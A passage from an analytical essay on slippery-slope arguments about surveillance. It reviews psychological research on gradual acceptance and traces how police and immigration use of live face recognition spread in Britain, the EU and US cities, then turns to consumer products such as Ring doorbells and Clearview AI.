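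Volokh expected attitude-altering slopes where people trust the institution that decides. If the backlash was a response to the ruling, a national government that forces A on an unwilling region may instead harden opinion there against B. In the first section's notation, p1 could then be lower than p0 in that region, even while it is higher elsewhere in the country.

### How a new case stretches a category

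People who take a permission as evidence about later cases have to decide which ones. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, think people do this by redrawing categories, an idea they had discussed in *The Slippery Slope Argument* (2006). Suppose a council comes to regard recording cameras as ordinary street equipment. That category now includes a device that films everybody, so its boundary has moved. A camera that also compares faces with a watchlist is now closer to the boundary, but a police drone that follows people home is still far outside it.

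Three experiments by Corner and colleagues supported this account. When the first step of an argument (A) and the last (B) were more alike, people thought A was more likely to lead to B and found the argument stronger. The researchers connect this with Bayesian decision theory, in which the argument's strength depends on how likely B is once A has happened and on how bad B would be. If people sort new cases by their similarity to accepted ones, it is reasonable to worry more about a B that closely resembles A.

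These experiments measured how people judge arguments and sort cases, not what governments do. A legislature can define its categories in writing. If a statute permits "cameras that record" and forbids "software that identifies", a resident's vague sense that the two are similar does not change the law, although it may weaken opposition to an amendment. Courts are probably more susceptible to category stretching, because much of their work is comparing new cases with earlier ones. Rizzo and Whitman's "sorites with precedent" is roughly how it would happen in a courtroom.

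The experiments also leave open whether a slope that people find believable actually exists. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) finds that conservatives are more inclined to slippery-slope thinking than liberals. It also describes earlier work in which the same argument was more persuasive when its conclusion seemed to fit the speaker. A warning can therefore be widely believed because of who gives it and who hears it. Anderson et al. note that only a few lines of research have examined the psychology of these arguments.

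### Gradual and sudden decline

Small-change tolerance predicts that people will accept in stages what they would refuse all at once. The best-known laboratory test of this idea in ethics has not held up.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed people pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. Participants could reject the estimate, or approve it by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. For one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other group, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. From the eleventh round on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates.

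Approvers had a mild conflict of interest because they earned 4% of every estimate they approved, or 56 cents on a $14 estimate. Approving an inflated estimate also carried a 10% chance of a check that would cost them $5, or 50 cents on average, so they gained only about 6 cents by approving it. The third and fourth studies changed the payments to test whether greed explained the result.

| Study | Participants | How approvers earned money | Inflated estimates approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
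|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of each approved estimate | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Share of each approved estimate | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first version | 73 | Share of each approved estimate | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second version | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

Even if these results are taken at face value, it is unclear whether they are about ethics. In the second study, participants made their own estimates after twelve rounds and earned money for accuracy. Those who had seen a gradual rise valued the jar at $11.14 on average, against $10.23 in the other group. Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that people had partly failed to notice the erosion. A simpler reading is that the first group had learned the wrong value for a jar of pennies and approved some inflated estimates because they looked about right. Voters who watch surveillance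 grow seldom make that kind of mistake.

More seriously, the result may not be real. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. It did not confirm the original result. He said he had lost faith in the paper's claims and did "not stand by them any longer". He had never had access to the raw data, and Gino had been involved in collecting it for all four studies. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work on its *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* page and marks it as failed. This may be the same attempt.

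Harvard Business School had already found in 2023 that Gino had committed research misconduct, as the Freakonomics Radio episode *Why Is There So Much Fraud in Academia?* recounts. She sued Harvard. The misconduct finding concerned other papers, so it does not prove that anything was wrong with the data on pennies. One failed replication also cannot establish that gradual change never makes a difference, but the percentages in the table are not good evidence that it does.

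Other researchers have studied people's own misdeeds. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues, who found that getting away with minor infractions made it easier for people to justify more serious ones. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) likewise lists gradual change among the things that help people excuse their own misconduct. It also mentions a "cheat-at-the-end" effect, in which people are more likely to cheat at their last opportunity, a pattern one would not expect if each small lapse simply led to a slightly larger one.

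The wider literature gives less support to a slippery slope. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) combined 132 results from 14,443 people who had done, remembered or imagined something bad and then had a chance to act again. They found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. When the second act was a good one, such as giving to charity, people who had started with a bad act were more likely to do it, by 0.27 standard deviations, apparently to make up for what they had done.

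Welsh's results could still be right. Ferguson and colleagues compared people who had done one bad thing with people who had not, whereas Welsh studied a series of growing temptations, and perhaps a series of very small lapses never produces enough guilt for anyone to make amends. Either way, the finding would apply most directly to people inside an institution, such as a police officer who looks up a friend's number plate as a favour and may later look up an ex-wife's. It is weak evidence about citizens who hear that the police have bought a new database.

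### From a small request to a larger one

Agreeing to something might change people more than hearing that it is allowed. In the foot-in-the-door technique, salespeople and charities ask for something small and, once the person has agreed, ask for something larger. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian housewives to let a team of men into their homes for two hours to list the household products there. Of the women who had earlier answered a few questions about soap, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier request.

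*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has since obtained so large an effect. It describes attempts to repeat their experiment in Ukraine and Poland. In 2003, the technique worked only in Ukraine. In 2013, it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to comply in general.

The technique looks more effective when averaged over many studies. Ferguson and colleagues combined 37 results from experiments in which both requests were for help, such as volunteering or giving to charity. People who first received a small request were more helpful by 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). If 30% of people would normally agree to the larger request, an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 49%.

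The size of the effect varied a lot, though. Ferguson and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.35 around the average. If the effects are normally distributed, about one experiment in ten should have an effect in the opposite direction. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found one situation where this happens. The second, larger request came either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or a new one. The first request made people more likely to agree to the second, except when the same person asked again immediately. In that case, they were less likely to agree than people who had heard only the large request.

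If the same holds in politics, a police chief who asks for cameras in March and for face recognition in April may do worse than one who waits, or than a different official who asks later. But the experiments differ from politics. Ferguson and colleagues left out decisions by organizations and any study in which the two acts took place in separate sessions, so their average describes individuals over an hour or so. The second request was also for more of something good. People who agree to help and then help more are being consistently generous, which doesn't show that people who accept one intrusion will accept a worse one.

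One explanation of the technique is that people infer what they are like from their own behaviour, so someone who has helped once starts to think of themselves as helpful. That could apply to the councillors who voted for cameras, or to someone who lets an app use their location and is later asked for their contacts. But most residents were never asked about the cameras, so they have no earlier agreement to be consistent with.

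Good behaviour can also lead to worse behaviour afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. In experiments where the second act was a bad one, such as cheating, Ferguson and colleagues found that people who had first done something good behaved worse, by 0.25 standard deviations. In principle, licensing could produce a slope from a praiseworthy A, as when managers who have just tightened a company's privacy rules feel entitled to a lapse elsewhere. But the evidence for it is shaky. Ferguson and colleagues report that a large replication of the best-known study found an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, down from 0.87 in the original.

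### Whether surveillance makes people favour surveillance

Selinger and Rhee (2021) argue in *Normalizing Surveillance* that findings of this kind in moral psychology support the claim that widespread surveillance will typically make people view it favourably. If so, more surveillance would create approval for still more, and privacy would go down a slippery slope. They think that privacy advocates' claims about normalization have been disturbing and rather speculative, and that advocates could answer sceptics by citing experiments.

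For this to happen, people who notice that a practice is common have to start thinking that it is right. There is some evidence that people confuse the two. In 2017 Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe reported that when people say how much television it is normal to watch in a day, their answer tends to fall between the amount they think is average and the amount they think is ideal. So as cameras become more common, the number people consider normal will probably rise, but the number they would like to see need not change. People's ideal amount of television was still lower than the amount they thought was average.

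Tankard and Paluck's surveys support the same conclusion, since people noticed a new norm but kept their own opinions. The rise in bias in 15 states is even harder to reconcile with the word "typically". These studies are about marriage and television, so applying them to cameras assumes that people respond to a device that watches them in the same way as to a right that other people gain. Selinger and Rhee are more careful about the slope itself, which they say could follow if the effect turns out to be pervasive. The research supports the weaker claim that seeing surveillance everywhere can make people think others accept it, and may lead some to accept it themselves.

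People may also stop objecting to cameras without coming to like them. Some no longer notice them, and others have given up objecting. Neither group would campaign for face recognition, but they might not resist it either. Small-change tolerance could therefore take a city from cameras to face recognition with no increase in approval. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog et al., 2024) builds a theory of normalization on intrusions like these, which are each too small to get much legal attention. To tell approval from resignation, a survey would have to ask people both whether they want a technology and whether they think opposing it is worth the trouble.

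A survey at a single point in time would not be enough to show that accepting one use of face recognition changes attitudes to the next. Suppose it found that people who unlock their phones with their faces are happier for the police to use face recognition. Using the phone might have made them more relaxed about the technology, or they might have chosen the phone because they were already relaxed about it. A better study would use Hehman's design. Researchers could find cities that installed cameras in different years for reasons unrelated to local opinion, such as the timing of a national grant, and ask residents about face recognition before the cameras arrived and for several years afterwards. If support for face recognition rose after each installation and stayed flat elsewhere, Selinger and Rhee would have much stronger evidence for their prediction.

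Living with a technology also gives people time to learn what is wrong with it. *Why the New Surveillance Doesn't Feel Like Surveillance at All* (Cotton, 2026) describes Americans spray-painting, cutting down and shooting at licence-plate cameras made by the company Flock, after the cameras had spread and reports of misuse had grown. In one case, a police officer in Florida was accused of using them to track his estranged wife's car hundreds of times. People who destroy cameras may be few and unusual, so their actions are a poor measure of public opinion. But most residents could not have objected to that kind of misuse before the cameras were installed.

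## Police face recognition in Britain, the European Union and US cities

In Volokh's camera example, a city votes to buy cameras that only record and later adds face recognition. Britain did the same over roughly thirty years. In October 2026 its interior ministry, the Home Office, published rules that would extend the use of face recognition by letting immigration officers look for people suspected of administrative rather than criminal breaches. The European Union banned most live face recognition by police before it became common. San Francisco and other US cities banned their own police from using face recognition at all.

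Critics often call this kind of expansion function creep. The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops complained in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021) that hundreds of publications a year used the term, although nobody had written a paper on what it meant. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". A police force's use of camera vans would fit this definition if the force began using them to find people with unpaid parking fines, so gradually that nobody got a chance to argue about it. Buying more vans would not, because the system would still be doing the same job. The term therefore covers only some slippery-slope events, since a government may also move down a slope by openly asking parliament for a new power and getting it.

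### From street cameras to police vans

British towns began putting up street cameras in the 1980s, and in the 1990s the Home Office paid for many more. In 1998 the London borough of Newham connected face-recognition software to its cameras and gave it a watchlist of known offenders. This was very close to Volokh's step B. James Meek reported in the Guardian article *Robo cop* (2002) that the system had yet to match anyone on the street to a face on the list.

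Police forces tried again once the software had improved. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and South Wales Police used it at the Champions League football final in Cardiff in June 2017. The results were still poor. In Cardiff, 2,297 of the software's 2,470 alerts were wrong. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Met's ten trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They could confirm only 8 of the 42 matches they counted.

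Both forces brought their own cameras, often on a marked van, rather than relying on those that towns already had. Ordinary street cameras may not be suitable because the software needs a face in focus and at high enough resolution, and only part of what a camera films meets those conditions, according to Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2025). A camera mounted high on a wall to record fights will often fail to meet them. British councils' earlier spending on cameras therefore saved the police less money than might be expected.

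### The Bridges judgment

Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, first while he was shopping just before Christmas 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and the system almost immediately deleted the data of people it did not match. He sued with support from the campaign group Liberty. By the end of 2018 the force had used the system about 50 times and scanned perhaps 500,000 faces. The watchlists in the deployments he challenged held between 400 and 800 people.

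He lost in the High Court in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for him on three points. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to send the cameras, so the intrusion on his private life was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Because the force had overlooked this, its data-protection assessment was also deficient. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

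The court rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. He wanted the judges to count the effect on everybody who had walked past the cameras. They replied that an intrusion of very little weight for one person does not become weightier because many other people experience it too. This reasoning makes small-change tolerance a legal rule, because a court that weighs each scan separately will find every one trivial, whether a force scans five hundred people or five million.

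Campaigners celebrated the judgment, which interrupted the use of the technology in South Wales. But the police also learned from it what a lawful deployment would need, mainly a published policy on watchlists and locations, a proper assessment and a test for bias. The College of Policing issued national guidance in 2022, and South Wales Police started using live facial recognition again that year. By then the law was less of an obstacle to other forces than it had been before the case, when nobody knew what the courts would require.

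### Arrests, accuracy and objections

The Met's annual report for the year to September 2025 records 203 deployments, more than three million faces scanned and 962 arrests. The software gave about 2,000 alerts, 10 of which were wrong. By then, the Met's watchlists often held more than 15,000 people, almost twenty times as many as the largest watchlist in the Bridges case.

Police forces usually divide false alerts by the number of people who walked past, which here gives about 0.0003%. The share of alerts that were wrong, which matters more to someone an officer has just stopped, was about 0.5%. By either measure the software was far more accurate than at the football final, when 93% of alerts were wrong. Eight of the ten people it wrongly flagged in London were black. The Met pointed out that ten cases are too few to prove bias, but an earlier test had given reason for concern. The National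 Physical Laboratory, which tested the software for the two forces, reported in 2023 that it produced more false matches for black people at low match thresholds. The laboratory found no significant difference at the setting the forces had chosen.

In October 2025 the Met began a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, of face recognition cameras fixed to street furniture. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the trial with 173 arrests, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find people the police want, although officers would have caught some of them anyway. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence that the cameras reduce crime,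 because it comes from one place and two years, with no comparison to similar areas, and was reported by the force that ran the trial. Volokh's erroneous-evaluation slope begins when people wrongly credit a policy with results like these and then support a broader one.

At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, officers used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaking court orders or registration rules. This was a change of purpose, since police first presented the technology as a way to find wanted people, and most of those stopped turned out not to have broken any conditions.

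One civil-liberties objection is that police forces and shops adopted face recognition "despite any specific legislation governing their use," as the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). Scanning also treats everyone in a street as a possible suspect, including the more than 99.9% who set off no alert. Mistakes can be frightening, too. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge held Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to keep young people away from knives, and asked for his fingerprints after the software confused him with someone else.

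Falling error rates address only the last of these complaints. Ball (2026) observes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that most criticism of mass surveillance has assumed it does not work very well. He says Londoners could tolerate cameras everywhere because nobody was watching the footage. If he is right, campaigners who focus on errors are relying on an argument that weakens every year, while more accurate systems give officials more reason to find new uses for them.

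The government has promised a law, and it consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its response on 4 November. Police would have to show that a deployment is proportionate and that intelligence suggests wanted people are in the area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework should also support the "adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies". Ministers had already put £11 million into tripling the number of face recognition vans, and the consultation paper, the Home Office's *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition* (2025), argued that use on a significantly greater scale would need a more specific law. The same law could therefore stop some uses while making others easier to expand, because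 it would remove legal doubts that have made some forces hesitate.

### The trial at Holyhead

In November 2025, Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people with no right to stay, tried live facial recognition at Holyhead, the port in north Wales where ferries from Dublin arrive. Britain and Ireland keep few routine passport checks between them under the Common Travel Area, and officials believed that people Britain had deported were returning by this route. The trial scanned more than 7,500 faces over six days, according to The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force*. Biometric Update's *UK live facial recognition trial on again at Holyhead for immigration enforcement* reports one arrest and no incorrect alerts.

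A third trial followed in February 2026. *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (Harkness, 2026) reports a total of three arrests in nine days. That is a small number, but a port where few travellers are on the watchlist will not produce arrests at the rate of a London high street.

Over the same year, officials kept revising the policy that governed the trials, and the wording of successive versions shows the expansion almost step by step.

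| Policy version | Who could be on the watchlist | Where and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, October 2025 | People returning in breach of a deportation order | A "time-limited" trial at a port in late 2025 |
| 2.0, February 2026 | Also people wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime | A port or ports, with no mention of a time limit |
| 2.3 and related documents, October 2026 | Potentially also people who have overstayed a visa or entered without permission | Possibly transport hubs and large public events |

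Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) contains the change between the first two rows and no longer describes the project as a proof of concept. For the last row, Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026) quotes papers in which officials wrote that the programme had entered its "formal delivery phase". The officials described searching for overstayers as a possible future use, and a spokesperson said the department was still considering further trials. Nobody had reported a deployment against overstayers by early November.

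Under the October policy's safeguards, officers need a specific justification for each deployment and may not act on an automated alert alone, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). But a person checking an alert can see whether two faces match, but probably not whether the record behind the photograph is correct. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, pointed to errors the Home Office had already made in its electronic visa records.

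Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the move from criminal suspects to administrative breaches a difference in kind, which is what Koops means by a transformative change. It is less clear whether the move was also imperceptible. The Home Office published the new policy on 8 October, so anyone could have read it, but the first critical press report came three weeks later. By 5 November, a day after the Guardian and Liberty wrote about the plans, the department had taken documents off its website, and Harkness found only an error message.

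Earlier police use made immigration use cheaper, quicker to arrange and easier to defend. Immigration Enforcement itself recorded part of this effect, which is evidence that slippery-slope arguments usually lack. For the first trials it used equipment and staff supplied by South Wales Police, Greater Manchester Police and the Home Office, so it did not have to buy its own system or train all the operators. It also relied on the national police guidance and on South Wales Police's work on bias, some of which the force had needed to do because of the Bridges ruling.

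But the government would probably have wanted this anyway. A month before the first trial, the Conservative opposition had proposed more face recognition as part of a plan to deport 150,000 people a year, and PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) describes a government struggling with one immigration crisis after another. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood has since decided to double the enforcement budget. If £11 million can triple the national fleet of vans, a department with that budget could have afforded its own within a year or two, so the earlier permission mainly affected the timing.

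The trial may have changed even less. The Detail's *Irish officials warned before mass facial recognition scans on Dublin–Holyhead route* cites internal documents in which the division planned to use the technology to find people in its "population of interest", a much wider phrase than "persons subject to a deportation order". If officials had the wider group in mind from the start, a successful trial did not persuade them to expand the search, and they had only begun with the people the public was least likely to defend. Both early versions of the policy also include a line that the document will evolve with the law, technology and "accepted use". This may be boilerplate, but it allows officials to treat public tolerance of one watchlist as a reason for a longer one.

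### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification (in practice, mostly live facial recognition) in publicly accessible spaces. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to ban live use without exceptions, but national governments wanted some, and the final text includes three groups of exceptions.

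Police may use face recognition to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in sixteen kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

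Even then, the police may search only for a specific person, and a judge or an independent authority must approve the search beforehand. In an emergency the police can begin without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and report each use to the national regulators. The exceptions apply only in countries that pass their own laws permitting them, and a country can permit all, some or none of them.

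Under that default, the ban stays in place if a European parliament does nothing. This is the biggest difference from Britain, where the Met had been scanning crowds for ten years before the government announced a specific law. By the time the British Parliament votes, police forces will already own and rely on face recognition systems, and a strict law would mean taking them away.

The ban has gaps, though. Police may still run recorded images through a face-recognition system, under looser rules for "high-risk" AI. The European Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would have postponed those rules but left the ban on live identification unchanged. Article 5 also applies only to law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences. The preamble excludes border-control areas from publicly accessible spaces. A search for people who had overstayed a visa might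 therefore fall outside the ban, although EU data-protection law would still restrict it.

Some countries have begun to test the Act's limits. In July 2025 police in the German state of Hesse started using live face recognition on an existing video system around Frankfurt's main station, under a state law meant for missing people, victims of serious crime and terrorist threats. Hungary went much further that spring, when it banned Pride marches and allowed the police to use face recognition to identify people who committed minor offences, including attending a banned march. Human-rights groups argued that this broke Article 5, but that depends partly on whether the searches are fast enough to count as "real-time". Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest in June despite the ban.

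Ireland's government has promised to let its police use live recognition only in emergencies such as terrorism or missing-person cases. The Act exempts Ireland from much of the ban because of an old opt-out from EU cooperation on policing, so the restriction is largely the government's own choice.

The exceptions also create a practical problem, because a police force that wants to find an abducted child within minutes needs the cameras, software and trained staff in place beforehand. Once it has them, adding a crime to the list of 16 would require little extra equipment or training. This would not surprise Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who want to ban face recognition outright. So far, there is little evidence that the exceptions have expanded this way in the EU. Hungary's government wanted to suppress particular marches, and it did not arrive at that use of face recognition by broadening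 searches for missing children.

### American cities

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. Oakland, Boston, Portland in Oregon and Minneapolis had passed similar bans by early 2021. The bans in San Francisco, Boston and Portland were still in place in 2025. Other places soon relaxed their restrictions. In 2021, Virginia barred its local police from using the technology without the state legislature's approval, but in 2022 it allowed them to use it with conditions.

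New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising, the city council let the police use it to look for suspects in violent crimes, but not for general surveillance. Douglas MacMillan and Aaron Schaffer reported in the Washington Post in May 2025 that officers had been receiving live alerts for about two years from Project NOLA, a private charity that ran a large network of crime cameras, more than 200 of them with face recognition. The police chief had suspended the alerts a few weeks before the article.

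This is the closest case to Volokh's camera vote in any of these places, since the camera network came first and face recognition followed. But voters never got to vote on adding face recognition. A charity added the software, officers accepted the alerts on their phones, and the council found out later. The ordinance restricted the police department but barely addressed a private group willing to do the scanning for it.

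MacMillan reported in May 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, which both had bans, had asked other forces to run photographs for them. He found five such requests from San Francisco, none of which led to a match, and at least thirteen from Austin. An unrestricted force would run far more searches, so the bans seem to have prevented most of them despite these workarounds.

A US city council can forbid its own police to use face recognition, but it cannot give orders to agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In early 2026 the federal government sent thousands of immigration agents to Minneapolis and the surrounding area. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how agents there used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs someone's face and searches for it in several government databases. Minneapolis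 had forbidden its own officers to do this five years earlier.

The Department of Homeland Security has used face recognition for more than immigration. Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged to Congress in June 2026 that the department had used it on protesters, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). Privacy experts worry that people will avoid lawful protests if they expect agents to identify them.

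Local police may get the same kind of tool. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE planned to offer an app for checking immigration status to possibly more than a thousand agencies. They would use it under 287(g) agreements, which let local officers carry out some immigration duties under federal supervision. ICE had more than 1,300 such agreements by early 2026, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. A police department whose city has banned face recognition is unlikely to sign one, but the county sheriff might, and sheriff's deputies often work in the same city.

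Expansion has not been entirely smooth even here. The border agency released an earlier app for local police in October 2025, but it was gone from Google's app store by December, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial recognition mobile app for local law enforcement*.

### Cameras, software and political demand

Newham's experience suggests that existing cameras were not the main reason face recognition spread. In 1998 it had the cameras and bought the software, but the software could not recognize people. British police forces later succeeded with their own cameras, and American immigration agents use their phones. Volokh's cost-lowering slope better fits Frankfurt and New Orleans, where existing camera networks gained face recognition. It also fits searches of recorded footage, because police can later search with a picture from any street camera.

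In *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* (2021), the American legal scholars Matthew Tokson and Ari Waldman use the term "surveillance creep" for the extension of familiar data-gathering equipment to new kinds of surveillance, as when traffic cameras later collect faces. They think using familiar equipment not only saves money but also makes judges more likely to treat a new practice as harmless. American courts also prefer to wait until social norms about a technology have settled before they rule on it, and in the meantime the police and the companies that sell the equipment shape those norms.

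Photographs probably mattered more than cameras, because face recognition needs a collection of known faces and governments had been building such collections for other reasons. Mobile Fortify draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). In Britain, the Home Office's guidance *Handling facial image search requests from within the Home Office* (2026) covers face searches of the passport and immigration databases by the department's own teams. A photograph that someone submitted for a holiday passport can therefore be used in a face search. These collections resemble Volokh's gun register, which made confiscation feasible whether or not anybody had planned it.

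Better software is the clearest common cause. It arrived everywhere at about the same time and first made live recognition worth having. But it cannot explain why places that could buy the same software behaved so differently. Scotland has street cameras and could buy the same systems as England. In February 2020, a committee of the Scottish Parliament found no justifiable basis for the national police force to invest in live facial recognition. The force shelved its plans, although no statute required it to, while forces in England and Wales went ahead. More than six years later, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, was still asking for legislation (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*).

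Political demand explains much of the rest. New Orleans loosened its ban when murders rose. The British and American governments both turned to face recognition when they wanted to deport more people, although they used quite different equipment and had very different laws. That similarity would be hard to explain as a slippery slope that started with street cameras.

There is less evidence that the public changed its mind. The British government cites strong support for police use, based partly on a survey of 3,920 adults, but a single survey cannot show whether people already approved before they saw the vans. Ball's impression is that Londoners have mostly become desensitized to cameras. Officials encourage people to see face recognition as a familiar kind of police tool. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, placed it in "the tradition of fingerprints and DNA". The comparison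 is fair for identifying suspects, but the cameras in Croydon scan the faces of all passers-by, and police do not take fingerprints that widely.

The restrictions that worked best were those that agencies wanting to use the technology could not change by themselves. South Wales Police could not overrule the Court of Appeal, and a German police force cannot add to the list in Article 5. Immigration Enforcement, by contrast, wrote its own limits at Holyhead and relaxed them within four months. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends that the promised British law put the general rules and main safeguards in an act of parliament and leave details to secondary rules, which are easier to update. This is sensible for camera settings and test procedures. But if the list of people whom officers may search for is also in the secondary rules,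 ministers could add visa overstayers, or anyone else, with much less debate than a new act would require.

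## Face recognition in doorbells, social networks and smart glasses

A company can add face recognition to its products with a software update, while a police force that wants it may have to persuade a council, a court or a parliament. Facebook used face recognition for years to suggest who was in a photograph, then stopped in 2021. In June 2026 journalists found that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had put face recognition code in the phone app for its camera glasses, although customers could not use it.

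In *Privacy Nicks*, Woodrow Hartzog, Evan Selinger and Johanna Gunawan argue that people come to accept such products because many small intrusions wear down their expectations of privacy. They add that American law makes this worse by addressing only large intrusions.

### Nicks and chops

A privacy nick is a use of technology that exposes people more than before but carries little risk of immediate harm. A chop carries a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk. Hartzog et al. distinguish the two by asking how much cheaper the technology makes surveillance, how far it departs from current norms, how much power it gives the watchers, and how many people it affects. If any of these is small, its use may be a nick.

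The effort needed to identify someone matters because it creates what they call obscurity, the protection people have when information about them is hard to find or interpret. A stranger in the street used to be hard to identify because nobody can remember that many faces. Legislatures had no need to forbid identifying strangers, so when software made it easy, there was often no law against it.

Their main example of a chop is Clearview AI, a company that copied more than three billion pictures from the internet and built a search engine for faces. Their example of a nick that is almost a chop is Ring, the video doorbell company that Amazon bought in 2018.

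| | Clearview AI | Ring doorbells |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of watching people | Far lower: a photograph of a stranger can lead to a name | Far lower: cheap, good footage from front doors |
| Departure from norms | Large: few people knew such a database was possible | Small: shops and banks already had cameras |
| Power for the watchers | Police can identify people almost at once | Police get a new source of footage |
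| People affected | Possibly billions | Millions of customers, and whoever passes their doors |

Most people first heard of Clearview in January 2020, when the New York Times exposed it. A sudden intrusion like this is easier to notice than a gradual one, but this one wasn't much easier to stop. Facebook and Twitter told the company to stop copying their users' pictures. In May 2020, Clearview said it would stop selling to private companies, and in 2021 Canada's privacy commissioner called its activities illegal. But by October 2021 it claimed to have ten billion images.

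Ring's cameras spread gradually, as individual households installed them. The company had partnerships with 400 police forces in August 2019 and with more than 2,000 police and fire departments by January 2021. It sold over 1.4 million devices in 2020, after several reports of serious privacy problems. At the end of 2025 Ring added optional face recognition, which lets owners label regular visitors, but did not offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, where laws restrict the use of biometric data. This resembles Volokh's camera example more closely than most police cases do, because the cameras were already on people's doors and the new feature was mainly software.

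The categories are loose, though. A product counts as a possible nick if the answer to just one of the four questions is "not much", so Ring qualifies despite scoring high on the other three. Almost anything less shocking than Clearview could be a nick, so we can't use the label to judge how likely a product is to lead to something worse.

### Why courts overlook small intrusions

American courts usually require a concrete injury before they provide a remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people suing in federal court must show a harm similar to those that courts have traditionally recognized, even when Congress has given them a right to sue. A woman whose neighbour's doorbell films her leaving for work every morning would struggle to show such a harm.

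Courts also tend to hold that people give up their privacy in anything they expose to others. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), the Supreme Court let the police search rubbish bags at the kerb without a warrant, partly because animals, children and snoops could get at them too. Judges usually consider the effect on one person at a time, as the British court did in the Bridges case.

Hartzog et al. think these habits are especially damaging because American privacy law often depends on whether someone had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". As people get used to doorbell cameras, they expect less privacy outdoors. A judge who applies the same test ten years later may therefore allow more surveillance, even if no legislature has voted to reduce privacy protection. Companies can also design their next products around the new expectation.

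They support the legal part of this theory with established doctrines. The evidence for the psychological part is weaker. They cite studies in which people familiar with a technology accepted it more readily, but these studies do not show whether familiarity or acceptance came first. The experiments on norms only partially support the theory.

### Google Glass and Facebook's retreat

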